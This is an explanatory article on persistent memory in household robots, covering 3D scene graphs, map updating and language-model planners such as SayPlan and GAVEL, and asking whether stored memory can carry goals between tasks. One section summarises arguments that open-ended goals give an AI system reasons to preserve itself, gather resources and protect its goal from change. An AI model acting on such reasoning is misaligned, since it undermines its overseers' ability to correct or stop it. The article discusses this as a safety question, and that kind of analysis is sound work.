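# Persistent spatial and episodic memory for mobile robots: what it stores, and whether it can carry goals

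## What is persistent robot memory, and why does it matter whether it holds goals?

Persistent robot memory is information that a mobile robot keeps after one task ends and can use in a later one. A household robot might keep a floor plan of the flat, a list of objects and where its cameras last detected each one, and a dated log of its own actions. These records describe the world and what the robot has done. Its goals normally come from elsewhere, usually from a person's instructions. It is not obvious, though, that memory and goals can be separated. If a robot has a record that the sink is half full of dirty dishes and that it stopped washing them partway through, it may already have most of what it needs to resume without a new command.

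An *episode* is one run of a robot on one instruction, from the command to success, failure or a stop. For example, "Bring me the blue cup" begins an episode that ends when the cup is in the person's hand, the robot gives up, or someone switches it off. Memory is *persistent* if it outlasts the episode. Notes that a robot keeps for fifteen minutes while it cleans a kitchen, and deletes when it finishes, are not persistent memory.

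### Acting on the current view

A robot's *policy* is the component that chooses its movements. It is now often a neural network that turns camera images and other inputs into motor commands. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which map images and a language instruction to robot actions. Developers often make them by adapting a model that has already learned from images and text (*Mem4Act*, 2026). In the simplest case, the policy is π(*a* | *o*, *g*), the probability of action *a* given the current observation *o* and a goal *g* expressed in words.

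Nothing in that expression refers to the past. Once a cup is behind the robot or inside a closed fridge, it is no longer in *o* and cannot affect *a*. The network's weights may still encode that cups tend to be in kitchens, but not where this particular cup is.

In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) measured how a lack of memory affects a robot's performance. In one test, a person puts an object in one of four drawers and the robot must then open the right one. A leading policy without memory succeeded 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The same policy also did no better than chance when deciding whether to add another scoop of coffee to a grinder.

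Even when no objects are hidden, a robot may need memory because different pasts can lead to the same view. In an example from *Divide-and-Remember* (2026), a robot watches a video of a moving cube and must then move a real cube the same way. The scene in front of the robot is identical after either of the two possible videos, so a sharper camera would not help it determine which motion to copy. This problem is usually called perceptual aliasing, and *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) treats it as a central reason robots need memory.

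Torne and colleagues' remedy combines a short stretch of recent video with a running summary in plain language. As a robot clears a kitchen, the summary first records that it has put a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter, then adds that it has picked up a bowl. The part of the system that picks the next subtask takes the current observation, the summary *m* and the overall goal *g*, and returns a subtask and a revised *m*. It never outputs *g*. But the goal still influences what the summary retains, because the researchers produced training examples by having a language model condense past subtasks into whatever was still relevant for the rest of the job.

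### Writer, store and reader

We can describe any memory by what writes to it, what it stores, and what reads it. In the blue cup example, an object detector writes an entry with the cup's name, its position and the time, and a database stores the entry. The *reader* is the component that looks things up in the memory and acts on what it finds. Here, it is the software that looks up the cup after a command to fetch it and steers the robot to the kitchen counter.

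In *Towards Agentic Robots*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly divide their survey of robot memories into writing, updating and retrieval. Updating means that the writer changes an existing entry. The survey uses "memory" only for information that affects later decisions without any change to a model's weights, which excludes what a network learned in training.

The memory's reader should be treated as a separate part because identical entries can have very different effects depending on what reads them. Suppose the store records three dirty plates in the sink. A reader that only answers questions uses the entry when someone asks whether there are clean plates for dinner. A reader with a rule to wash whatever is dirty uses the same entry to send the robot to the sink. You could not tell the two robots apart by inspecting the store alone.

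### Spatial and episodic memory

Most of these memories belong to one of two families, according to whether they record chiefly where things are or chiefly what happened.

To build a spatial memory, a robot has to work out its own position (*localisation*) while building a map of its surroundings (*mapping*). Pangaliman, Sison and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Spatial Memory Representations for Efficient Robot Navigation*, define spatial memory as the persistent data structure that encodes the map. One of the oldest forms is the occupancy grid, which divides space into cells and marks each as free or occupied. With 5-centimetre cells and 4 bytes per cell, a building floor of 3,000 cubic metres takes about 96 megabytes. A robot can use this grid to avoid driving into a table, but the grid doesn't record that the object is a table.

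A *semantic map* adds that record by attaching meanings, such as object names, to positions. A 3D scene graph is a semantic map that stores rooms and objects as nodes and the relations between them as edges. Other maps let a computer render new views of a room. A neural field stores the scene in the weights of a network that returns colour, density or meaning for a queried position, while Gaussian splatting stores it as many small coloured blobs.

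Many systems use *embeddings* to find things by description. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a piece of text, and embeddings with similar meanings lie close together. CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of images paired with text, produces embeddings of both images and text in one shared space. A robot can therefore store an embedding for each object and later compare it with the embedding of "something to drink from", even if that phrase was never on a list of labels. This is called *open-vocabulary* search. Pangaliman and colleagues calculate that storing embeddings of 512 numbers each for a million map points takes about 2 gigabytes.

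*Episodic memory* is a time-stamped record of what the robot observed or did, and where. The term comes from the study of human cognition. *Learning to Forget* (2026) lists forms of episodic memory in machines, including log files, structured databases, vectors inside a neural network, and more recently text written by a large pretrained model. The vectors are flexible but hard for people to interpret, which is part of the appeal of text.

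When the cup moves, a map of current positions needs only the new one, while a log can keep both positions with their times. The log can therefore support an answer about where the cup was on Tuesday. Many systems combine maps and logs. *eMEM* (2026) stores every observation with a position and makes the collection searchable by place, time and meaning, for questions such as which objects are near the charging station.

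Two kinds of component often read a robot's memory. A *vision-language model* takes images and text, and can answer questions about a stored picture. A *planner* turns an objective and a description of the world into a sequence of actions, and in many recent robots it is a language model. SayCan (2022) was an early system that tied the language model's choices to what the robot could physically do. This matters because a language model can write a fluent plan that cannot work, such as one that puts milk into a closed fridge. According to the survey *From Perception to Action* (2026), 35% of language-model plans in the simulated homes of VirtualHome failed because an action's precondition was not met.

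In many current robots, one model plans the task and another controls the robot's movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced one such planner from Google in July. According to SiliconANGLE, the planner sends its plan to a vision-language-action model, which turns the steps into motor commands. The tasks can run to hundreds of steps over several minutes.

### World state and objectives

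A planner needs two inputs, world state and an objective. *World state* is which objects exist, where they are and what condition they are in. An *objective*, or goal, is a condition that the robot acts to bring about or keep. "The blue cup is on the living-room table and has coffee in it" is world state. "The blue cup is to be clean and in the cupboard" is an objective. Both could be stored in the same database in the same format, so the difference has to lie in what the robot does with them.

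Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use a similar chore as a running example, in which the robot has to find the cup, wash it, and put it in a specified place. Their illustration shows an outlined mug where the mug should end up, and only the caption makes clear that the outline is a goal and not something the robot has observed.

Their example also shows that a robot can know where everything is without knowing how much of the job is done. Progress depends on what has happened so far and on what counts as finished. The robot can complete every motion at the sink and still leave the cup dirty, so whether the cup is clean has to be checked separately. Some robots therefore keep a *task state*, a record of the current objective, the steps done and the steps remaining.

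Most objectives end when their episode ends. A *standing objective* is active in every episode without anyone repeating it. For example, a robot might have to keep the flat tidy whatever else it is doing.

### Why it matters whether tasks end

One well-known proposal for safe AI relies on tasks that end. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI could take the form of many services instead of a single agent with long-range plans. In LessWrong's summary, a service delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time.

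In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal concerning the indefinite future gives a system reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and protect the goal from change, because these help with nearly everything long-term. This thesis is known as instrumental convergence. Drexler accepts it but points out that it depends on the goals being long-term. A system whose whole job is to translate one sentence gains nothing from resources it could use next year. Pursuing them would be wasteful, and developers can train out that waste when they optimise the system for its task. This is also true of highly intelligent systems, which can work on narrow goals as well as broad ones. Drexler then argues that essentially all practical tasks are naturally limited in scope and duration or can be made so. The argument relies heavily on this last claim, and a robot that lives in someone's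 home for years is a good test of it.

Drexler accepts systems with broad knowledge. Translation, for example, improves with wide knowledge of history, sport and chemistry, but it is still a bounded task. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) extends the point to memory. He expects persistent world models to be valuable, but he thinks they do not require a continuing "self" with drives of its own. A note to the essay lists design choices that create "persistent goal-maintenance" among the ways goal-directed behaviour could arise. Drexler therefore has no objection to a lasting map in itself, but he might see a lasting goal as a problem.

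A robot that gets its goals only from each new instruction fits this picture, however detailed its map. A robot that carries goals forward fits it less well. An objective such as keeping the flat tidy can have a narrow scope and a small energy budget, but it has no end date, and Drexler's case against self-preservation and hoarding relies on tasks having one. A standing objective doesn't make the robot dangerous, since a thermostat has one too, but we can no longer be reassured by the task ending. An engineer can find and delete a goal stored in a labelled field. But if the goal arises from a map, a log and a capable planner in combination, the robot may have a lasting goal that nobody decided to give it, with no single entry to remove.

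Wiping the memory after every episode would avoid the problem, but it would also make a household robot much less useful. The robot would have to search the flat again for each cup, and would have no record of whether it had already fed the cat. Many designs still forget between tasks. Of the 27 memory systems that Qin and colleagues compare in their survey, 9 retain their memory across episodes. But there is pressure to make memories last longer, and Torne and colleagues name weeks, months and years of deployment as a direction for future work.

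It is still an open question whether a memory that records only the world, and stores no objective, can carry a goal from one episode to the next. The question arises with records of a person's habits and with maps shaped by earlier tasks, but unfinished work is the plainest case. Suppose a robot's battery runs out while three plates are still in the sink, and the next morning someone asks it to fetch a pair of glasses. The map contains the plates and the log contains the interrupted washing-up, but neither contains an instruction to finish the dishes. Whether the robot goes back to the sink after delivering the glasses depends on what system reads those records and how that system handles unfinished tasks.

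## What does a 3D scene graph record, and how is it kept up to date?

A 3D scene graph can represent three dirty plates in a sink with a node for each plate, a node for the sink, and three edges that mean "inside". *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition that covers most versions. In this definition, edges have a direction, and both nodes and edges can carry attributes. A *grounding* assigns each node the part of 3D space it occupies, and an optional function sorts the nodes into layers. If any of these parts varies with time, the result is a 4D scene graph.

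### Layers, edges and attributes

In a home, the layers usually run from the building at the top down through floors, rooms and places to objects. Edges between layers show what contains what, linking a mug to the kitchen and the kitchen to the ground floor. The meaning of "place" varies. In some graphs it is a spot of free space, with edges to other spots that the robot can reach in a straight line. In Rotondi and colleagues' illustration it is a functional area within a room, such as the kitchen counter. The layers save work because a robot fetching a mug from the kitchen can ignore the contents of every other room.

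Edges within a layer connect things at the same level. Many are spatial, such as "next to". Others record that a handle is part of a fridge, that one box is smaller than another, or that a switch controls a particular light. Control relations are hard to identify by sight because few visual clues link a switch to its light.

Node attributes can be geometric, such as a centre point and a bounding box (the smallest box that encloses the object). They can also describe what the object is, with a class name, material, colour, embedding or sentence of text. Some attributes change over time, such as the angle of a door or whether an appliance is on. When the robot opens a cupboard, its software should change the cupboard's attribute from "closed" to "open".

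### From scanned buildings to live maps

In *3D Scene Graph*, Armeni, He and colleagues (2019) built the first of these graphs from finished 3D scans of buildings. An object detector labelled panoramic photographs, software projected the labels onto the scan and combined those from different camera positions by weighted vote, and people checked the results. The graph had layers for buildings, rooms, objects and cameras. An object's attributes included its material, volume and "action affordance", meaning what someone can do with it. The method assumed that nothing in the building moved.

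A robot can't wait for a finished scan, so *Hydra* (Hughes, Chang and Carlone, 2022) builds the graph in real time as the robot explores. It keeps a detailed volumetric model only of the space within 8 metres of the robot and passes the results to the graph as the robot moves on. The graph's bottom layer is a mesh, a surface made of small connected polygons. Hydra groups mesh points of the same class into objects and gives each object a label, a centre and a bounding box. It merges a new object with an existing one if they have the same class and the centre of one lies inside the other's box.

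Hydra finds rooms using only the shape of the free space. Each place node stores its distance to the nearest obstacle. Hydra removes every place closer than some threshold, which has the same effect as thickening the walls until the doorways close. The remaining places fall into separate clusters, which become the rooms. Hydra tries about ten thresholds between 0.45 and 1.2 metres and takes the median number of clusters, so a single bad threshold has little effect. An open-plan kitchen and living room may still come out as one room, because no doorway separates them.

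Small errors in a robot's estimate of its position add up as it travels. When Hydra recognises somewhere the robot has been before, it corrects the accumulated error and shifts the mesh, places, objects and rooms together. The rooms in this version had positions but no names. A later version, in *Foundations of Spatial Perception for Robotics* (2023), also classifies rooms and runs in real time on the onboard computer of a four-legged robot.

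### How ConceptGraphs builds a graph

Systems of Hydra's generation could label objects only with classes from a fixed list. *ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023) removed this limit by building the graph with general-purpose vision and language models, without training them further. Many later systems take a similar approach.

The input is a series of colour images, each with a depth reading for every pixel and a known camera position. A segmentation model, Segment Anything, divides each image into regions that look like separate things, without naming them. CLIP computes an embedding for each region. The system then uses the depth readings to convert each region into a 3D point cloud, and a clustering step discards stray points.

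Next, the system has to decide whether it has seen this thing before. It compares the new detection with every stored object whose points partly overlap the new ones, and computes a score:

*s* = (1 + *c*)/2 + *r*

Here *c* is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and *r* is the fraction of the new points that lie within 2.5 centimetres of a stored point of that object. Both halves of the score therefore run from 0 to 1. The detection joins the highest-scoring object if that score exceeds 1.1, and otherwise becomes a new node.

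Suppose the robot sees a mug from a second angle. If *c* is 0.8 and 40% of the new points lie close to the stored mug, the score is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and the two views merge. A bowl touching the mug might have *c* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1. Its score would be 0.9, so it would get its own node. Even a perfect visual match needs more than 10% overlap to merge, so the rule identifies objects partly by their position.

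The system merges two views by pooling their points and averaging their embeddings. If the stored embedding **f** comes from *n* earlier detections and the new detection has embedding **f′**, the merged embedding is (*n***f** + **f′**)/(*n* + 1). One odd view therefore barely changes the embedding of an object the robot has already seen many times.

Once the system has processed all the images, a vision-language model, LLaVA, describes each object from its ten best views. GPT-4 then condenses the ten descriptions into a short tag and a caption. It can also reject the object as invalid if the descriptions conflict.

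The last step adds relations between objects. The software measures how much each pair of bounding boxes overlaps, then keeps a minimum spanning tree, which links the objects without any loops. For each remaining link, GPT-4 receives the two objects' captions and positions and names the likely relation, such as "a on b". It receives no images at this stage, so it infers an "on" edge from text and coordinates alone. A tree over 50 objects has at most 49 edges, so most pairs have no recorded relation. GPT-4 can also draw on general knowledge to produce edges such as a backpack that "may be stored in" a closet.

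According to *Probabilistic Scene Graphs* (Ali, Antonazzi and colleagues, 2026), HOV-SG extended open-vocabulary graphs to rooms and floors, with searchable features at every level, and Clio divided objects more or less finely depending on the robot's tasks.

### How accurate are the labels?

Gu and colleagues asked human evaluators to check graphs of seven scanned rooms and offices. The evaluators accepted 71% of the object captions and 88% of the relations. Most of the wrong captions came from LLaVA, a vision-language model, and such models have improved greatly since 2023. The system also sometimes missed small or thin objects and stored others twice.

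Results also depended on how the graph was searched. In a laboratory, the researchers made ten requests that contained a negation, such as "something to drink other than soda". Picking the object whose CLIP embedding best matched the request failed on all ten, while a language model that read the captions in the same graph got all ten right.

More recent comparisons mostly use *mean intersection over union*, or mIoU. To compute it for mugs, you count the points labeled as mug in both the system's output and the correct answer, and divide by the number labeled as mug in at least one of them. The mIoU is the average of this score over all classes. The measure is strict. If a mug has 100 points and the system labels 100 points as mug, but only 50 of them correctly, the score is 50/150, or 33%.

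*HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an mIoU of 16.3% for ConceptGraphs, 20.8% for HOV-SG and 31.6% for its own system on ScanNet, a collection of scans of real interiors. On Replica, the collection that Gu and colleagues used, the figures are 16.5%, 23.8% and 29.9%. HoloAgent-0's ScanNet score rises to 47.4% when common classes count for more, which suggests that rarer classes lower the average. The unweighted score may be more relevant to a household robot, which spends much of its time fetching and tidying small objects.

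A high mean intersection over union (mIoU) doesn't show that the graph will represent a mug with the same node from one day to the next. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and illustrate the stability of object identities with examples rather than a score.

### When someone moves the mug

If a robot maps a mug on the kitchen counter and someone moves the mug to the study while the robot is charging, the mug's node becomes *stale*, meaning it was correct when the robot recorded it but no longer is. If the robot later sees the mug in the study, the new points don't overlap the old ones, so the ConceptGraphs matching rule creates a second node. The graph then records the same mug twice until something deletes the old node.

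The robot never saw the mug move, which is probably the usual case in a home. In *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments*, Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues (2026) still count such a move as motion, which the robot can't perceive directly but can infer from the result.

A robot can cope with stale nodes by checking them on arrival. Gu and colleagues asked a robot for "something to wear for a space party" after moving the shirt it had mapped. The robot drove to the old position, where a vision-language model found no shirt. A language model then proposed the laundry bag as a likely place. This can let the robot complete a single errand, but it has already made a wasted trip, and other systems that use the map may make the same mistake.

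A robot can also scan the room again and replace the whole graph. Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Open-Vocabulary 3D Scene Graphs for Long-term Language-Guided Mobile Manipulation*, found that ConceptGraphs needed 27 minutes to do this in a 40-square-metre space. The robot could instead keep each graph as a dated snapshot, which would preserve the history but store the walls and furniture again each time.

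### Keeping only the latest state

Correcting only what has changed takes less work. *DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this with a map of voxels (small cubes of space) instead of a graph. Each occupied voxel stores its position, an embedding, how many times the robot has observed it, the latest image that shows it, and when it was last observed.

DynaMem deletes a voxel when the camera can see through it. If the map shows a mug 1 metre away in some direction, but the depth camera now measures 1.5 metres in that direction, the mug can't still be there. DynaMem ignores anything beyond 2 metres, where depth readings are less reliable.

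In three rooms where the researchers kept moving objects, a robot with DynaMem completed 70% of 30 pick-and-place requests. OK-Robot, a similar system with a static map, completed 30%. OK-Robot failed in 53.3% of trials because it couldn't reach a moved object, compared with 6.7% for DynaMem. DynaMem can also report that an object is missing and search for it, so deletion doesn't account for the whole gap.

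In an offline test that separated some of these effects, success fell only from 70.6% to 67.8% without deletion. It fell to 59.2% without the check in which an object detector confirms that the requested object appears in the stored image. Stale positions therefore seem to have caused fewer errors in this test than false matches, such as returning a blue cup for a red one.

Yan and colleagues' system, DovSG, corrects a scene graph locally. It compares stored points with a new image and deletes those whose depth has changed by more than a threshold, or by a smaller amount if their colour has changed too. It then recomputes the edges only for the affected objects, whatever they were resting on, and the other objects resting there. If someone takes a mug off the counter, DovSG recomputes the edges for the kettle beside it but not for anything in the bedroom. An update takes about 1 minute, compared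 with 27 minutes for ConceptGraphs.

As published, the deletion rule uses the absolute difference in depth, so placing a cereal box in front of the mug would also delete the mug, even though it hasn't moved. DynaMem's rule avoids this by deleting only what should have blocked the camera's view.

To test DovSG, the researchers gave a robot two tasks in a row. Before the first task began, they changed objects needed for the second in ways the robot could detect during the first. DovSG completed both tasks in 35% of 240 trials, compared with 5% for OK-Robot. Better grasping contributed to the difference, but OK-Robot succeeded only when objects had moved slightly and failed all 160 trials with larger changes. DovSG also had trouble with large moves. Leftover embeddings sometimes matched the request and sent the robot to the object's old location.

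A robot can also update its map from its own actions. In HoloAgent-0, the robot can mark a mug as carried, or as absent from a counter, after grasping it successfully. Zhou and colleagues also let a user's correction change the map, such as by renaming a room. These updates work even if the camera has no clear view of the change.

### Keeping past states

DynaMem and DovSG lose an object's old position once they correct the map. *Khronos* (Schmid, Abate and colleagues, 2024) continually re-estimates how the scene looked at every earlier moment, so new evidence can change the robot's record of the past. If the robot finds an empty counter at noon, Khronos also has to revise its estimate of how the counter looked at 11 o'clock.

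Khronos groups sightings of an object into *fragments*, each covering a short period in which the object barely changes. A fragment records that the object was present during that period but can't show that it was absent at other times, because the robot may have been looking elsewhere.

To tell these cases apart, Khronos stores lines of sight from the robot to the walls and other background surfaces. If a line passed through the spot where the mug used to be and reached the wall behind, the mug was gone. If something blocked the line before that spot, the line provides no evidence about the mug. Khronos marks an object as absent only if at least 60% of the relevant lines within a 5-second window indicate that it is gone. It then estimates that the object disappeared halfway between the last evidence that it was there and the first evidence that it was gone. For a mug last seen at 9:00 and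 found missing at 11:00, the estimate is 10:00, which is the best guess if every moment in between is equally likely.

The map still misses changes in a place until the robot returns there. In a run through a university building, the map showed two chairs in their old arrangement until the robot came back and observed the new one.

Khronos's change detection was unreliable. In two simulated scenes, it found between 52% and 69% of the changes, with a precision of 21% to 31%, so most of the changes it reported were false alarms. The simulator also supplied perfect object labels, which a real robot wouldn't have. The scenes contained only 6 and 8 lasting changes, so the percentages are rough, but a household history with this error rate would record many moves that never happened.

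### Uncertain nodes and repeated runs

Most scene graphs store a single best estimate for each object. If a robot glimpses half a mug from across the room and stores a centre and a size, later steps will treat that estimate as being as reliable as one based on twenty close views. Ali and colleagues instead keep a probability distribution over possible graphs. They represent each object with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution that describes its position and extent, and also track how certain the Gaussian's parameters are. A poorly observed mug then has less influence when the system matches or merges it with new observations.

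This kind of uncertainty concerns measurement. A robot may have measured the mug's position to the millimetre on Monday and still not know whether it is there on Friday. Ali and colleagues leave questions about time to other work. Rotondi and colleagues list beliefs about past, present and future states as an open problem, and they raise the possibility of no longer giving frequently moved objects a fixed node. The kitchen's node could instead record that mugs tend to be there.

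It is also unclear how much a graph depends on the run that produced it. Samuelson, Slade and Mangelson (2026), in *Open-Set 3D Scene Graphs for Field Robotics*, tested this outdoors by driving an instrumented motorised wheelchair through an RV park several times. They judged the resulting graphs relatively consistent in structure and meaning. The graphs could still be inaccurate, because a system can make the same mistake on every run. Across the wider study, the robot reached requested objects nearly 70% of the time but identified larger regions poorly, with an average F1 score of 0.359 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms).

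### One mug, field by field

The table shows what a node for the mug could contain if it combined the fields of several systems. The values are invented.

| Field | Example entry | Where the field appears |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 41 | Gu and colleagues |
| Tag | mug | Gu and colleagues |
| Caption | a blue ceramic mug with a chipped rim | Gu and colleagues |
| Centre and size of bounding box | (2.8, −0.4, 0.9); 12 × 9 × 10 cm | Gu and colleagues |
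| Embedding | a long list of numbers | Gu and colleagues |
| Material | ceramic | Armeni and colleagues |
| Action affordance | can hold liquid | Armeni and colleagues |
| Room | room 2 | Hughes and colleagues |
| Supporting object | on the counter | Yan and colleagues |
| Last observed | Monday, 18:42 | Liu and colleagues |
| Period of presence | Monday 08:10 to Tuesday 10:00 | Schmid and colleagues |
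| Uncertainty of position | 2 cm | Ali and colleagues |
| Condition | dirty | Rotondi and colleagues |

None of these fields specifies what should happen to the mug. "Dirty" comes closest in the table, but it only describes the mug's condition. Some people refill the same mug at their desk all day and don't want anything done about it when it's dirty. The affordance describes what someone could do with the mug, but nobody wants most of those actions done at the moment.

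Edges can come closer than attributes to expressing a goal. ConceptGraphs might link the mug to a cupboard with "may be stored in". That edge reflects a language model's general knowledge of where mugs go, so it could be wrong for this household, which may keep its mugs on hooks. Rotondi and colleagues' illustration includes an edge labelled "waits for". If that edge connected a person to the mug, the graph would record the person's aim as a fact about them.

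A developer could easily add a field called "target location" and set it to "top cupboard", since the general definition of a scene graph allows such an attribute. But the mug would stay on the counter unless some program read the field and acted on it.

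## Where is the goal when a planner uses a scene graph?

*SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) describes one planner that uses a scene graph, designed for buildings with many rooms. Rana and colleagues write the planner as π(*a* | *I*, *G*), where *a* is the plan, *I* is an instruction in ordinary language and *G* is the graph. The graph exists before anyone gives an instruction. Because SayPlan keeps the instruction and the graph separate, it is easy to trace where its goal comes from and where it goes.

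### Search, plan, check

SayPlan's graph has the usual layers of floors, rooms and objects, plus a node for the robot and a network of waypoints that link the rooms. The node for a coffee machine stores its room, position, colour, current state ("off") and the actions it allows.

SayPlan gives the graph to a language model, GPT-4, as text. The full graph of the test office takes up 6,731 tokens (words or pieces of words), and SayPlan's fixed instructions take about 3,900 more. Together they exceed GPT-4's limit at the time, which was 8,192 tokens. SayPlan therefore starts with a collapsed graph, which for the office shows only the rooms and waypoints and takes up 878 tokens.

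The model searches this graph with two commands. *Expand* reveals the contents of a room, and *contract* hides them if they are irrelevant. SayPlan also keeps a search history of the rooms the model has expanded, so that the model doesn't reopen one it has rejected.

Once the model has found everything it needs, it writes a plan with steps such as "go to the kitchen" and "open the fridge". A classical path planner fills in the waypoints between rooms, using a shortest-path method such as Dijkstra's algorithm. A simulator then runs the plan on the graph, one action at a time. If the plan tries to take a banana out of a closed fridge, the simulator returns an error in words, which SayPlan adds to the next prompt. In the experiments, the model could revise its plan up to five times.

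### One errand, step by step

Rana and colleagues give a full example for the instruction "make a coffee for Tom and place it in his room". Each row of the table shows what the model's next prompt contains after the step on the left. "Fixed text" describes the robot's actions, the possible object states and the output format.

| Step | Visible graph | Rest of the prompt | Search history |
|---|---|---|---|
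| Start | Five rooms, five waypoints, the robot in Bob's room | Fixed text, instruction | Empty |
| Expand Tom's room | Adds a bed and a closed wardrobe | Fixed text, instruction | Tom's room |
| Expand the kitchen | Adds a closed fridge and a coffee machine that is off | Fixed text, instruction | Tom's room, kitchen |
| Expand Jack's room | Adds nothing useful | Fixed text, instruction | Tom's room, kitchen, Jack's room |
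| Contract Jack's room | Hides its contents | Fixed text, instruction | Tom's room, kitchen, Jack's room |
| Expand Bob's room | Adds a bed, a closed wardrobe and a blue mug inside it | Fixed text, instruction | Tom's room, kitchen, Jack's room, Bob's room |
| Propose a first plan | No change | Fixed text, instruction, error: the mug is not accessible | No change |

The first plan fails because the robot tries to take the mug out of a closed wardrobe. The second plan opens the wardrobe first, and the simulator accepts it. The robot will then carry the mug to the kitchen, run the coffee machine and leave the mug on Tom's wardrobe.

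The goal is in the instruction, and SayPlan has to repeat the instruction in every prompt. The search history couldn't replace the instruction, because a robot could look in Tom's room, the kitchen and Jack's room for many different objects. At each step, the model compares the instruction with the visible graph and works out again what is still missing.

SayPlan's algorithm returns only a plan. After the robot carries it out, the mug is in Tom's room and Bob's wardrobe is open, since the plan never closes it. The coffee machine is off, as it was before. SayPlan assumes that objects stay where the prebuilt graph places them, so it would need an updating method from another system to record even these changes. With such a method, the new graph would show the moved mug and the open wardrobe, but not Tom's coffee, because SayPlan's list of object states has no entry for a full mug. The graph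 also wouldn't record whether the wardrobe is open because the robot neglected to close it or because Bob likes it that way.

### A plan can pass the check and miss the goal

Rana and colleagues tested SayPlan on 90 instructions. Sixty asked it only to find things, half on a real office floor with 37 rooms and half in a three-storey home with 28 rooms from Armeni and colleagues' collection. With GPT-4, the search found a suitable part of the graph for 86.7% of simple requests and 73.3% of complex ones. The search almost always failed with the older GPT-3.5, while people succeeded every time. GPT-4 had trouble with counting, distances and negation, as in "Find me an office that does not have a cabinet".

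The other 30 instructions asked for plans in the office. The researchers judged separately whether the robot could execute each plan and whether it was correct, meaning that it did what a person would do to meet the request. For 15 simple instructions, all the plans were executable and 93.3% were correct. For 15 longer ones, 86.6% were executable and 73.3% were correct.

The checking loop accounts for much of the plans' executability. Two baselines lacked the loop, and one of them also lacked the path planner. The better baseline produced executable plans for 80% of the simple instructions and 13.3% of the long ones. The worse one did so for 13.3% of the simple instructions and none of the long ones. The published table lists the better results under the baseline with no path planner, but the labels are probably reversed. The same table reports missing waypoints in 60% of that baseline's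 plans, so at most 40% could have been executable, yet the results listed for it average 47%.

Executable plans could still be wrong. One instruction was to wash the dishes on the lunch table and then put the clean cutlery in a drawer. In SayPlan's final plan, the robot took a plate, a fork and a knife straight to the drawer without washing them. The simulator accepted the plan because each action was possible. It receives the plan and the graph but not the instruction, so it couldn't have detected the omission. In SayPlan, only the language model compares the plan with the goal.

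### Planners that write the goal down

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) translates the instruction into a goal graph, a partial graph of the relations and states that must hold at the end. "Wash the plate" becomes washed(plate). A checker predicts the graph that a plan would produce and rejects the plan if any part of the goal graph is missing. It would reject a plan that took the dirty plate straight to the drawer.

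The goal graph uses the same vocabulary as the world graph, so washed(plate) can mean either that the plate is clean or that the robot has to make it clean, depending on which graph it is in. If the translation is wrong, the checker will enforce the wrong goal.

GAVEL also imposes requirements that come from neither the instruction nor the graph. Before it ends, a plan must close any container it has opened and switch off any safety-critical appliance it has switched on. Under these rules, the robot would have to close Bob's wardrobe. The rules apply to every plan without anyone repeating them, so they amount to a small standing objective, stored in the checker's code. But they cover only what the current plan has changed. If a battery failure left the wardrobe open yesterday, today's check wouldn't require the robot to close it.

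Wang and colleagues compared several planners on 100 long tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household activities. With a small language model, Qwen3-8B, a single unchecked plan succeeded 41.2% of the time. Adding a loop like SayPlan's raised this to 76.4%, and GAVEL reached 91.8%. GAVEL fixes simple errors itself, for example by inserting a step to open a closed container, whereas SayPlan asks the model for a new plan.

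Stronger language models still needed checking. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.6% of the time with a single unchecked plan and 99.2% with GAVEL, and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 38.6% and 99.4% of the time. The researchers didn't run these two models with a SayPlan-style loop, so other kinds of feedback might have produced some of the same gain.

*OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also separates the goal from the world model. One language-model component turns the instruction into formal goals and constraints and writes them to a shared working memory. A symbolic planner then searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies them. Unlike SayPlan, OntoPlan updates the world model with the predicted effects of the actions after each subgoal, so a later request starts from the altered states.

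Their tasks also show that the final state may not be enough to define a goal. One instruction asks the robot to take Sam's T-shirt from the bed, wash it, and put it back on the bed. To score the result, Nam and colleagues require that the shirt was in the washer at some point while the washer was running. Unless the graph records that the shirt is clean, the graph will look the same before and after the task.

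Across 150 tasks in five homes, OntoPlan succeeded 89% of the time and the researchers' own version of SayPlan 27%. That 27% is far below SayPlan's original results, but the largest of these homes had 1,269 objects and a plan had to satisfy every scoring condition. Both systems used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. When the researchers replaced OntoPlan's symbolic planning with a single GPT-4o call, success fell to 31%. The OntoPlan and GAVEL studies both evaluated plans in symbolic simulations, which leave out physical failures such as dropping a plate.

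At the start of each episode, the language model in *FEIJOA* (Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) turns the instruction into a list of subgoals, each with a description of what counts as finishing it. The system stores this list separately from its recorded scan of the rooms. The planner completed 35 of 50 tasks on a real four-legged robot with an arm. Of the 15 failures, 13 came from physical skills such as grasping and 2 from misidentified objects or bad reasoning.

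Agarwal and colleagues search the original images because a graph built before the instruction may lack details that the instruction depends on, such as which soft toy is wearing a bow tie. On 103 requests to identify objects, their method found exactly the right ones 94.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a language model reading a captioned scene graph. A general vision-language model scored 96.1% when it received every image at once, but this works only if the whole scan fits in its input.

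### What an object allows and what someone wants

None of these world graphs needs to contain a goal, but many contain affordances. In SayPlan, each wardrobe's node lists "open", "close" and "release" (putting something down there). The simulator uses these lists to reject impossible steps, such as switching on a bed. They can't be lists of objectives, because a wardrobe can't be open and closed at the same time.

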